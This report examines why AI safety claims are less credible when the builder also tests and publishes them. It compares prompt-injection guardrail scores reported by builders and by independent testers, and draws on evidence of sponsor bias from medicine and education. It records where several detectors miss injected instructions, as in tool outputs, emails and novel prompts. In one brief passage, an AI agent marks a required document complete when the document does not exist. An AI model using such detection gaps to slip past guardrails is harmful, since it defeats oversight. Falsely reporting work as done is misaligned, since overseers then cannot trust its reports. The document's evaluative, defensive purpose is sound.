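# Credibility of safety claims when builder, tester and publisher are one party

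## What it means for one party to build, test and publish

A safety claim is a public statement that a tool or model prevents or detects a stated harm to a stated degree, for example that a filter "blocks 97% of attacks". Large AI developers make such claims about their models, and so do small laboratories, solo researchers and companies of a few people that sell safety software. Among the smaller developers, one party often builds the tool, picks or writes the test, runs it and publishes the score. The builder is the person or organisation that made the tool and gains if others believe it works. A self-evaluation is a test that the builder designs, runs and reports.

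Qualifire is a typical case. It sells guardrails, which are programs that screen what goes into or comes out of an AI system and block what they classify as harmful. In *Sentinel*, Ivry and Nahum (2025), who work at the company, presented a guardrail of the same name against prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a language model will read so that the model obeys the attacker. They pooled prompts from seven public collections with 1,400 synthetic ones, trained Sentinel on 90% of the pool and tested it on the other 10%. They reported 98.7% accuracy, against 84.8% for a rival from the company ProtectAI. They also ran four benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with agreed answers), one of which Qualifire had written. On that one, Sentinel scored 0.976 and the rival 0.652 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. They posted the paper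 on arXiv, which screens submissions but does not send them to referees.

A year later, Liu (2026), a researcher at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, tested Sentinel alongside fourteen other detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Liu set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs and measured the share of attacks it still caught. Sentinel caught 61.1% and 21.9% in two sets where the attacks sat inside the output of software tools that AI agents call, and 4.6% in a third where they sat inside emails, tables and code. At its default setting, it also flagged 18.2% of ordinary emails, web pages and software documentation. Sentinel was trained on prompts, so the gap is no sign that Ivry and Nahum misreported anything. But a buyer who wanted a guardrail for an agent could not have predicted these low figures from the headline figures.

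Accuracy, the share of all cases that a tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide because it counts missed attacks and false alarms alike. Suppose a test has 300 hostile prompts and 700 harmless ones, roughly the mix in Qualifire's pool. A guardrail that misses 30 attacks and raises no false alarms is 97% accurate, and so is one that catches every attack but blocks 30 harmless prompts. The first has a recall (the share of harmful cases caught) of 90% and a false positive rate (the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged) of 0%. The second has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 4.3%. Recall quoted alone can also mislead badly. *CourtGuard* (2025), another builder's paper, used Qualifire's benchmark to test a plain detector based on Google's Gemma 3 model. The detector caught 98.6% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless prompts.

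A held-out test uses cases that played no part in building or adjusting the tool. Qualifire's 10% barely meets that definition, because those cases came from the same collections as the training data. A later revision of *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes a detector called prompt-shield, went further by adding three published benchmarks that had no role in the design. Pattern matching detected at most about 35–45% of subtle attacks. The revision describes the benchmark testing as independent evaluation. Other people made the benchmarks, but the builder still ran them and reported the scores. From here on, this report uses "independent review" in a stricter sense, to mean testing or checking by someone who gains nothing from the result and whom the builder cannot overrule.

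### First, second and third parties

Testing laboratories and certifiers in other industries have standard terms for who performs an assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, calls an assessment first-party when the person or organisation that provides the product performs it. This category includes designers, owners, investors and promoters. It also includes outside consultants who act for the provider and under its control, so hiring someone to run the test does not by itself change the category. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, usually a purchaser, though consumer groups and regulators that protect consumers also count. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

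Qualifire's 98.7% is therefore a first-party result, while Liu's is a third-party result because he had no detector of his own to promote. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) shows what a test from the user's side looks like. It tested how well eleven guardrails detected instructions planted in legal contracts, which a law firm would want to know before buying one. Some flagged nearly everything and others almost nothing. None was clearly better than a simple list of word patterns, and the paper concludes that none was usable for the job.

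ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence from impartiality. Independence is freedom from another party's control or authority, while impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, which the standard describes as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A laboratory that depends on a vendor's fees may be independent without being impartial. This is why the definition of independent review above requires both that the reviewer has nothing to gain and that the reviewer cannot be overruled.

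### Conflict of interest, honesty and competence

The standard account of conflict of interest comes from medicine, where the political theorist Dennis Thompson set it out in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993). On this account, a professional has a primary interest, such as the quality of research, and secondary interests, such as income. Thompson's later restatement, *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about the primary one. Because the conflict lies in the circumstances, it exists whether or not anyone's judgment has slipped, and it implies no bad motive.

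For a builder, the primary interest is an accurate account of what the tool does. The secondary interest can be sales, but Thompson also lists recognition and career advancement, and explains that rules focus on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts more. *Prompt Injection Guard*, a model description on the sharing platform Hugging Face, presents a detector that its maker built as part of a 35-day portfolio project aimed at a job at Anthropic. The detector is not for sale, but a good score could help its maker get that job.

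Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. According to Thompson, undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger relative to the person's normal income, when the tie is longer and closer, and when the person has more discretion. The harm is greater when the stakes are higher, more people are affected, and the person is less accountable to others. A two-person vendor does badly on most of these factors. The product may be the founders' whole livelihood, they make every decision about the test themselves, and no disinterested colleague reviews the result. Thompson does give a reason to keep such people involved, since the discoverer of a treatment may be the only one able to help design a valid trial of it. The same is true of a builder who knows where the tool tends to break.

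People judge circumstances to be risky from experience with similar cases, and researchers in medicine and social policy have recorded much of that experience as numbers. A risk ratio is how many times as often an outcome occurs in one group as in another. If 60 of 100 company-funded trials favour the company's drug and 50 of 100 other trials favour it, the risk ratio is 1.2. An effect size is the difference a treatment makes, measured in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be compared. A tutoring programme that adds 5 points on an exam with a standard deviation of 25 has an effect size of 0.2.

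An honest party can still be biased when it tests its own system. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* describes how researchers can unknowingly favour a marketable result when they design experiments and when they collect, analyse and present data. It considers this potentially a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because the researchers cannot see that their behaviour has changed. Self-evaluation can also produce unfavourable results. *CourtGuard* reports that its multi-agent detector caught, on average, 25 percentage points fewer of the attacks in Qualifire's benchmark than the plain detector did, while clearing 3 points more of the harmless prompts.

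Independence doesn't guarantee competence either. In 2025 Mozilla.ai compared nine open guardrails on a public benchmark, BIPIA, and concluded that a university-built detector called PIGuard was effective against injections hidden in documents. The university publicised PIGuard's top ranking (Miller, *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*). Liu then searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. These did not include the attacks reserved for testing, and it is common to train on one half of a benchmark and test on the other, but both halves came from the same generator. At a 1% false-alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Mozilla.ai was independent of the PIGuard team but still relied on the test that suited PIGuard best, which shows why reviewers must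 be, in Thompson's words, "genuinely independent and effective".

### From a tool to a published claim

A party that builds, tests and publishes a tool makes four decisions between getting the tool to work and publishing a result: which test to use, how to score it, what to release and how to word the result. In other fields, someone without a stake in the result normally reviews each decision.

A builder that runs its own test chooses the cases, the rival tools and the measure. A journal's referees would ask whether the cases resemble the tool's claimed use and whether the comparison with rivals is fair. A customer would test the tool on its own cases. Qualifire's internal test used prompts from the same collections that Sentinel was trained on. This gave Sentinel an advantage over ProtectAI's detector, which was trained separately, and a referee would probably have pointed this out.

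Scoring involves many choices, such as where to set the threshold, what to do with runs that crash, and how to average. Clinical trials deal with this through preregistration. The test and analysis plan is filed in a dated public record before the data exist, so a journal or regulator can compare the final report with it. A referee would also check the arithmetic. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful), so on any single set of cases it must lie between the two. Ivry and Nahum report a recall of 0.991, a precision of 0.986 and an F1 of 0.980, which is lower than both. Averaging over several subsets can produce this result without any error, but they do not explain how they averaged.

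A builder that is also the publisher decides what outsiders see. It can publish anything from a bare score to an open release, which includes the code, test cases, raw outputs and scores behind a claim. An open release allows reanalysis, a fresh analysis of someone else's data. The US Food and Drug Administration obtains patient-level data from drug companies and can rerun their analyses. Qualifire kept part of its data private, and Ivry and Nahum acknowledge that nobody can fully replicate the training without it. A builder can also publish nothing after a disappointing run, and then no outsider learns that the run took place.

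Finally, the party that builds and tests a system also words the claim, and it can easily shorten "98.7% average accuracy on an internal test set" to "98.7% accurate". Drug regulators approve the text of a label for this reason. Ivry and Nahum conclude that their benchmark results are strong evidence of "superior generalization capabilities", which is a broad claim to base on four sets of prompts and one main rival.

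A small vendor can publish a claim without anyone performing any of these checks. No referee reviews a company website or a model description on Hugging Face. ISO/IEC vocabulary places review and decision between the test result and the attestation (the statement issued at the end), but the small vendor skips both steps.

A company can separate some of the roles by itself. *IBIB* (2026) is a benchmark for business AI systems, written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells such systems. They disclose this, leave their employer's products out of the comparison, make a named role accountable for the answer key, and never change an answer or a scoring rule after seeing a vendor's response. They concede that readers cannot check a private set of questions. A vendor that wants to advertise its own guardrail can copy most of these rules but not the most important one, because it cannot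 leave its own product out.

### Why small labs test themselves

The plainest reason for one party to build, test and publish is money. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a study of machine-written reviews of scientific papers, states that evaluation by experienced, independent human reviewers would have strengthened its results but was too expensive for the team. Another reason is speed. *Prompt Injection Guard* took about 28 minutes to train on a rented GPU, and any outside review would have taken far longer. Its maker could report an accuracy of 1.00 soon after training, based on 1,754 held-out cases from the same four datasets that supplied the training data.

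Qualified outsiders are also scarce. Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges of AI output, spent several hundred hours interviewing specialists to learn what good answers look like in their fields, more than a two-person firm could manage. There is no obvious place to apply for an outside audit either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed plan for such audits, covers only the developers of the most capable models.

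The argument from cost has weakened, however. Liu alone directed the re-test of fifteen detectors on public benchmarks, with an AI assistant writing the code and drafting the paper. The study was limited by lack of access. Liu left out commercial detectors that run only on their owners' servers, and another detector that required permission Liu never received. A small builder that cannot pay for an outside test can therefore make one fairly cheap by putting its model online for download.

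Builders acknowledge the problem themselves. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) calls it "self-refereeing". The software company Comet, announcing its own guardrail, warns that testing on data resembling the training set "flatters most published numbers". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Forum AI's judges, says that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework". Yet Forum AI validated its judges against experts it had recruited itself, on test sets that it keeps private so that vendors cannot tune their models to them. That is a sound reason for keeping the test sets private, but it means readers must again take the builder's word for the results.

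*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) discusses a "builder-as-subject" conflict in its own design. To limit it, the team preregistered the study, scored 80.7% of the answers with a fixed rule that required no judgment, and released all the code. A language model judged the remaining answers, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, double-checked a sample that included 663 rows of its own output. The team concludes that the pattern of results weakens the concern but does not fully eliminate it. An early version of *IACDM* (2026), a method for developing software with AI assistance, let the AI agent tick off its own checkpoints, and the agent regularly marked a required document as complete when the document did not exist. The developer describes a check that depends on the good faith of the party being checked as "an instruction wearing the appearance of a lock", and now has a separate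 process record whether the tests passed.

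## How much better builders' own evaluations look in medicine and social programmes

Since the mid-1990s, medical researchers have published hundreds of comparisons between company-funded trials and other trials. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 of them in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and reached overall conclusions favouring the product 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

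Cochrane rates the evidence behind the first ratio as moderate in quality and the evidence behind the second as low. It had only four papers on side effects, and the interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to tell whether sponsored studies play down harms. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. A separate Cochrane review examined whether authors' financial conflicts of interest made a difference in systematic reviews, which pool earlier trials. Two studies gave no evidence that reviews with such conflicts reported different results, but seven studies showed that these reviews reached conclusions in favour of the treatment 1.98 times as often as other reviews.

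### A bias that quality checklists miss

Reviewers of clinical trials use a standard checklist, the risk-of-bias assessment, to check, among other things, whether treatments were assigned at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and assessors knew who was getting which treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the report covers the planned outcomes. On most of these items, Cochrane found no difference between sponsored studies and the rest. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and assessors unaware of the treatment), which they handled satisfactorily 1.25 times as often. A reader who relied on the checklist would therefore rate sponsored studies as at least as sound as the others and have no reason to discount their results.

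The bias must enter somewhere that the checklist does not cover. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) lists three places: how the researchers frame the question, how they actually conduct the study, and whether they report all of it. A trial can follow every rule of good method and still compare a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, adds the choice of patients, the length of the trial and the definition of success. Sismondo, a philosopher who co-wrote an earlier version of the Cochrane review, thinks industry funding should itself be an item on the checklist. He infers bias from the gap between industry-funded studies and the rest because he sees no reason for non-industry funding to skew results in a consistent direction, but in some fields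 there is such a reason.

Sismondo also argues that "sponsorship" understates what companies do. They spend roughly 70–75% of their trial budgets on contract research organisations, which run trials to order, and company statisticians often analyse the data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) supports part of this account. It examined the 600 most cited trials from those years. Industry paid for at least part of 409 of them (68.2%) and for all of 303. Company employees co-wrote 354 (59.0%). Company analysts worked on the data of 280, and 125 of those had no outside analyst.

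Of the 409 trials with industry money, 364 (89.0%) reached a conclusion in favour of the sponsored treatment. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because successful trials probably attract more citations and the study has no matching figure for trials without a sponsor. Comparisons within the 409 are more informative. Conclusions were favourable in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry, against 80.2% of those with other funders as well. They were favourable in 91.5% of trials with a company author and 78.8% of those without one. Siena and colleagues say their results do not necessarily prove bias, and a company might well fund its most promising treatments alone.

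As with blinding, the trials funded by industry alone did well on the formal requirements. Readers could find the protocol for 91.8% of them, compared with 72.1% of the other trials, and the statistical analysis plan for 86.5%, compared with 62.0%. But only one of the 303 industry-only trials had data already available to others, compared with 15 of the other 297.

Some comparisons find no gap. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, which covers trials from 2013 to 2015, found larger effects under for-profit than under non-profit funding in cancer, infectious disease and neurology, but not in cardiovascular disease, diabetes or autoimmune disease. It found no difference among trials of devices and procedures. That exception would matter for software, which resembles a device more than a drug, but Cochrane found, from four papers, that sponsorship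 was associated with favourable conclusions to a similar degree for devices and drugs. A 2023 study of cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, found no association between industry involvement and effect size. However, industry had funded 88% of its trials, and according to the study, the remaining 12% may have been too few to reveal an association.

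### Developers who test their own programmes

The developer of a reading scheme or an assessment form is a better comparison for a two-person software vendor than a large drug company is, because the same few people may design the product, train its users and write the paper.

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations*, used the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of education studies that reviewers have rated for quality. Their one-page summary, *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, reports that studies conducted or funded by a programme's developer produced average effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies of the same programme did, after adjustment for other features of the studies. At that ratio, a tutoring programme that adds 5 exam points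 in independent studies would add 8.5 in its developer's own. A study by an outside firm counted as the developer's if the developer paid for it, much as ISO/IEC counts a consultant under the provider's control as part of the first party.

Inflation on this scale matters most where true effects are small, as they often are in social programmes. Valdebenito, Eisner and colleagues (2018), in *School-based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, pooled 37 studies of programmes meant to keep pupils from being suspended or expelled and found an effect size of 0.30. The update by Valdebenito, Gaffney and colleagues (2025), *School-Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion. An Updated Systematic Review*, covered 67 evaluations, found an effect of 0.104, and called for more independent evaluations. The update also included non-randomised studies and used a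 different statistical model, so the fall does not measure evaluator bias. But a school choosing between two programmes with true effects near 0.1 could easily pick the worse one if only that programme's developer had run its own study.

Knowing how a study was designed may not help the school much. Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington (2021), in *Effectiveness of school-based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, reviewed 100 evaluations and found that the programmes cut bullying by roughly 18–19% and victimisation by roughly 15–16%. Results varied widely between evaluations, and differences in method, such as whether the researchers randomised, explained little of the variation.

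Of the tools studied in this literature, violence risk assessments are the most similar to guardrails. Clinicians and prison staff use them to score people on a fixed list of factors and sort them into risk groups. An assessment can miss a future offender or flag a harmless person, just as a guardrail can miss a harmful prompt or flag a harmless one. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) used data on nine common tools from 83 studies with 30,165 participants to compare studies co-written by a tool's designer with studies by others. It measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags a person who goes on to offend divided by the odds that it flags one who does not. A ratio of 1 means the tool is no better than chance. The average ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones.

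The difference in recall, the share of future offenders a tool flags, is large. If a tool wrongly flags 20% of people who will not offend, the odds of a false alarm are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by the designers' figure of 6.22 gives 1.56, or a recall of about 61%. Multiplying by the independent figure of 3.08 gives 0.77, or a recall of about 44%. An institution that relied on the designers' figure would expect to miss 39 of every 100 future offenders but would actually miss 56.

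This result is less secure than it looks. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers' studies, too few for Singh and colleagues to compare designers with outsiders tool by tool. Of the 92 independent samples, 37 concerned three tools for which they had no designer's study. One of those three, the Psychopathy Checklist, began as a measure of personality, not risk. When the researchers counted people at moderate risk as low risk instead of high risk, they no longer found a clear gap. After they adjusted for type of offence and participants' age and ethnicity, the evidence for the gap became borderline (p = 0.08), although the estimate did not shrink.

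Earlier reviews had also disagreed. One found a higher correlation between score and outcome in studies by the tools' designers (0.37) than in other studies (0.28). Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had designed two of the three tools in that review, then reanalysed the literature on their own tools, including unpublished studies, and reported similar accuracy in both groups of studies.

A designer or translator of the tool wrote or co-wrote 25 of the 83 studies. None of the 25 disclosed this, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for such a disclosure. Reviewers have since changed their practice. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022) leaves designers' studies out of its main analysis and reports that only the developers had published validations of two of the tools. A 2025 review, *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for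 Violent Extremism*, reports that the lead developer of the TRAP-18, a commercial instrument, co-wrote most of its validation studies and may receive royalties. The reviewers stress that they allege no misconduct, and note that developers commonly carry out the early studies because they know the instrument best.

### Better products or better delivery

Builders' studies may show better results than other people's for two innocent reasons. Companies may pay for trials only of products they have good reason to think will work, or the people who made a programme may deliver it better than anyone else.

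Comparing tests of the same product removes the first explanation. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) does this for antidepressants and antipsychotics, because different companies, governments and universities had often tested the same pair of drugs against each other. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, and in one of the three with other funding. All of these trials were double-blind and randomised, and measured the same standard outcomes.

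Oostrom found that across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over the weakest treatment in the trial (usually a placebo, where there was one) was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved. That is 49% of the average advantage, which was 0.35. Oostrom also found that companies fund more effective drugs than governments and universities do, and tend to test them against weaker competitors. Some of Cochrane's figure of 1.27 may reflect better products, but the gap remains when the products are identical.

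Timing explains little of the gap, which shrank by only about 15% when Oostrom excluded trials from before the drug's approval. Timing could matter because makers test a drug early, and one that did well by chance in its first trials would look worse later no matter who paid. She also could not trace the gap to dosage, trial length or the kind of patients enrolled, though her estimate of how much these explain together is imprecise and she could not observe everything about how the trials were run. She attributes most of the gap to disappointing trials that the sponsors never published.

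In education, Wolf and colleagues also compared studies of the same programme, and report evidence that developers did not simply choose more effective programmes to evaluate. They suspect that developers withhold some weak results. Wolf told The Hechinger Report, in *The dark side of education research*, that there was some fraud but that it did not explain the overall pattern. She said that developers believe in their products and want a study that shows them at their best.

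The second explanation, better delivery, is harder to dismiss. A risk assessment depends on the person who fills it in, and a designer may train the raters carefully and make them follow the manual. Singh and colleagues found that neither the raters' training nor their agreement with one another accounted for the gap, but the test was weak because only 37 of the 104 samples included any report of training. Better delivery can hardly explain much of the difference in Oostrom's drug trials, because a pill has the same contents whoever pays for the trial, and in a double-blind trial the staff do not know which pill they are handing out.

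When differences in delivery explain the gap between a builder's result and an independent one, the builder's figure is accurate but holds only under conditions the builder supplies. A school that buys the programme without the developer's trainers should expect a smaller effect than the published one.

### Interests other than money

Psychotherapy researchers seldom own the treatments they study, but many of them trained in one and believe in it. This is called researcher allegiance. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (2015) compared trials with and without signs of allegiance, across 30 meta-analyses and 240 trials. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) in favour of the preferred therapy, where 1 would mean that allegiance made no difference. The lower end of that interval is close to no effect, and the difference was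 not significant for cognitive behavioural therapy alone.

Researchers' allegiance to one therapy can also affect how well they deliver its rival. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (2025) pooled trials that compared humanistic therapy with other kinds. Many of the researchers favoured the other therapies, and in many trials the humanistic group did not receive a genuine course of treatment. The review also cites earlier research in which supportive therapy for depression did as well as other psychological treatments after controlling for allegiance. It describes allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, not a deliberate attempt to skew results. One remedy it mentions is to have proponents of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of a trial. Safety vendors could copy this by letting each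 competitor configure its own tool before a joint test.

In one body of research, studies without industry money found larger effects than those with it. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, reviewed animal experiments on statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, as a treatment for fatty deposits in the arteries. The average effect was 1.99 standard deviations in 23 studies without industry sponsors, 0.67 in 12 with mixed funding and 0.73 in three funded by industry alone. Yet, as usual, studies with any industry money more often concluded in favour of the statin (18 of 19, compared with 21 of the 28 without).

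Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company gains from a low estimate at this stage, because an over-optimistic animal study could lead it into an expensive clinical trial of a drug that will fail. Once the clinical trial is under way, the incentive reverses. Companies may also have left many animal studies unpublished, which would explain why so few turned up. A striking effect helps an academic researcher publish and win the next grant. That would be enough to push academics' estimates up, although Krauth and colleagues did not test this explanation. The labels are also not entirely reliable, since 52 of the 63 papers had no statement about the authors' conflicts of interest.

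If academics in a field do lean one way, Sismondo's premise fails there, and the gap between sponsored and other studies no longer measures the sponsors' bias alone. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues against treating every belief or ambition as a conflict, because everyone has such interests, while commercial money multiplies one set of them across a whole literature. This is a fair point about a field, where partisans of rival therapies may offset each other, but it applies less well to a single guardrail. The builder's pride, career and sales all benefit from the same high score, and no opponent is testing the tool in the hope that it fails.

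### What carries over to software

A buyer cannot correct a vendor's 98.7% accuracy by dividing it by any of these ratios, because Cochrane's 1.27 is based on counts of favourable studies, Wolf's 1.7 on effect sizes and Singh's doubling on odds. The drop from Ivry and Nahum's figures for Sentinel to Liu's is not an estimate of builder bias either, because Liu used different attacks, a different threshold and a different measure. An estimate like Oostrom's would need repeated tests of the same guardrail on the same task, some by people with a stake in the result and some by people without one.

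The lesson about checklists does apply to guardrail papers. A paper can use a held-out test, name its rivals and report recall alongside the false positive rate, but the builder will still have decided what counts as an attack. Medicine's reporting rules now cover such decisions. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for trial reports, recommends that a report state what part the funder played in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the trial. Under the same rule, most small vendors would have to state that they did all of this themselves.

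Oostrom's results are also relevant to the tables in which vendors compare their products with competitors'. When she compared only industry-funded trials with each other, where each drug's maker had reason to favour its own, the gap rose to 83% of the average advantage. In pairs of drugs with at least one unsponsored trial, it was 39%. Two vendors' tables can therefore differ from each other by more than either differs from a neutral test.

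Delivery matters less for software than for therapy or teaching. If a builder releases the model and its settings, anyone who runs the same inputs should get nearly the same scores. The remaining problem is configuration, because a builder knows which threshold suits which task and a customer may leave the default in place. Scores are harder to reproduce for a tool that runs only on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can change it between the test and the sale.

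Repeating a test, as Liu did, also costs far less than the $35 million that Oostrom cites as the average for a late-stage clinical trial. But the low cost also helps the builder, who can run a benchmark forty times in an afternoon and keep the best result, with no registry to list the other runs. A drug company cannot repeat a trial that way.

Attackers rewrite their prompts once they learn what a guardrail blocks, a problem that trials of antidepressants don't have. An independent test a year after release may therefore give a lower figure than the builder's, even if the builder's test had no flaws. A study of guardrails that ignored the test dates would overstate the builders' bias.

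But the medical ratios come from a field with drug regulators, trial registers and journal referees. Outsiders could read the protocols of 82% of the trials that Siena and colleagues examined. Small vendors work without such checks, so these ratios give no reason to expect less bias from them.

The statin studies suggest that a buyer should ask why a test was run. A small firm deciding whether to spend its last months of funding on a guardrail has good reason to test it harshly, but at launch it has an incentive to be lenient. The earlier result would usually be the better guide for a customer, though the firm doesn't have to show it to anyone.

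## Choosing the test, the rivals and the measure

The design of a test can favour its author, as trials of antipsychotic drugs show. If the choice of cases, competitors, settings or measure favours one side, running the test carefully and honestly will not correct the bias.

### The rival's dose

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed head-to-head trials of the newer antipsychotics. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors read the abstracts of 30 company-sponsored trials, with drug names and doses masked, and judged which drug came out ahead. They picked the sponsor's drug in 27. The review also sorted 21 of the reports by drug pair and by which of the two makers had paid. All but three favoured the sponsor's drug, so trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions.

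They then read the full reports for features that might have helped the sponsor, of which dose was the most concrete. Studies from the mid-1990s had found that risperidone works best at 4–8 mg a day, and that higher doses cause more movement problems without working any better. Risperidone's maker ran some trials at 2–6 mg, while competitors consistently used higher doses, with some trials allowing up to 12 mg. Trials of olanzapine often capped the dose at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.

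The choice of patients and of measure could also favor the sponsor's drug. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were first tested against it, so some patients in those trials may already have tried it without success. The reports seldom said whether the trials had excluded such patients. Heres and colleagues also question trials that focus on weight gain when doctors already know that the sponsor's drug causes little of it and the competitor's causes a lot. The sponsor could have predicted the winner of such a trial, even if every figure in it is correct.

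Heres and colleagues call most of these biases subtle, do not accuse the companies of deliberately misleading anyone, and concede that they cannot prove the biases affected the results. The two authors who looked for the biases knew who had sponsored each trial. Oostrom studied far more trials and could not trace the sponsors' advantage to dosage. The dosing examples therefore show how a respectable trial can favour its sponsor, but not how much of the overall gap comes from dosing.

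The circular ranking in the paper's title disappears when researchers pool the trials. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine superior to risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone superior to quetiapine.

Public funding does not guarantee fair dosing either. Olanzapine also did relatively well in CATIE, a large publicly funded American trial, but MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports complaints that some of its competitors were underdosed. Patients on olanzapine typically took about 20 mg a day. The equivalent dose of ziprasidone would have been 160 mg, but patients on ziprasidone took about 113 mg.

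Heres and colleagues suggest that a drug trial's sponsor ask the maker of the competing drug to propose its dose, since the maker knows the drug best. A guardrail's closest equivalent to a dose is its threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt. A vendor that tunes its own threshold but leaves a rival's at the default may be testing the rival at the wrong threshold.

### Outcome measures that fit the programme

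In education, the people who build a teaching programme often write the exam as well. Betsy Wolf, who led the comparison of developers' studies with independent ones, later reviewed such exams and other measures with Erica Harbatkin. According to EdCentral, their review covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, and separated measures made by a programme's developer or the study's authors from measures made by others. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, cite its main result, that effects within the same study were 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations larger on the developers' or authors' measures. The pupils, teaching and evaluators are the same in both cases, so the gap must come from the measures.

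A researcher's own test may show a larger effect than an independent test because the independent test is too broad. A programme that teaches fractions will show little effect on a general mathematics exam, whereas a fractions test measures what the programme was meant to change. A less innocent explanation is that the researcher's test fits the programme too closely. It may use the programme's own phrases and examples, so that pupils improve on those questions without learning much that they could use elsewhere.

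Gilbert and Soland tried to tell these apart by looking at pupils' answers to individual questions in 54 sets of results from 32 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations on independent measures and 0.14 higher on researchers' own. Effects also varied more from question to question on the researchers' measures, as one would expect if researchers tried to write questions that suited the programme and succeeded with only some. On one vocabulary test, the effect for a single word, "settle", was over 3 standard deviations, against an average of about 0.5. The programme had reportedly not taught that word directly, so even the people who write a test cannot always explain why a question favours them.

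That variation accounted for only about 15% of the gap. Halpin, in *Statistical Methods and Sensitivity Analyses*, used a different method to study a programme that had an effect of 0.30 on a researcher-made measure and 0.05 on an independent one. Halpin attributes 68% of that difference to effects on particular questions that would not carry over to other questions on the same subject. The two estimates are too far apart to settle the matter. Gilbert and Soland mostly had to compare different studies, and describe their work as exploratory.

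The same ambiguity affects guardrails. A company that writes its own test prompts will think first of the attacks it built the tool to stop. That is reasonable if the tool has a narrow purpose and the company says so, since nobody should mark down a detector of planted instructions for missing hate speech. But a buyer cannot tell from the score alone whether the test suits the task or only covers what the tool was built to catch.

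### Public prompts and new ones

Many builders test on public prompt collections, which are free and already labelled, instead of writing their own prompts. That choice can affect the result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025), of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, ran ten guardrails from Meta, Google, Alibaba and others on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. All nine guardrails for which Young gives both figures did worse on the new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

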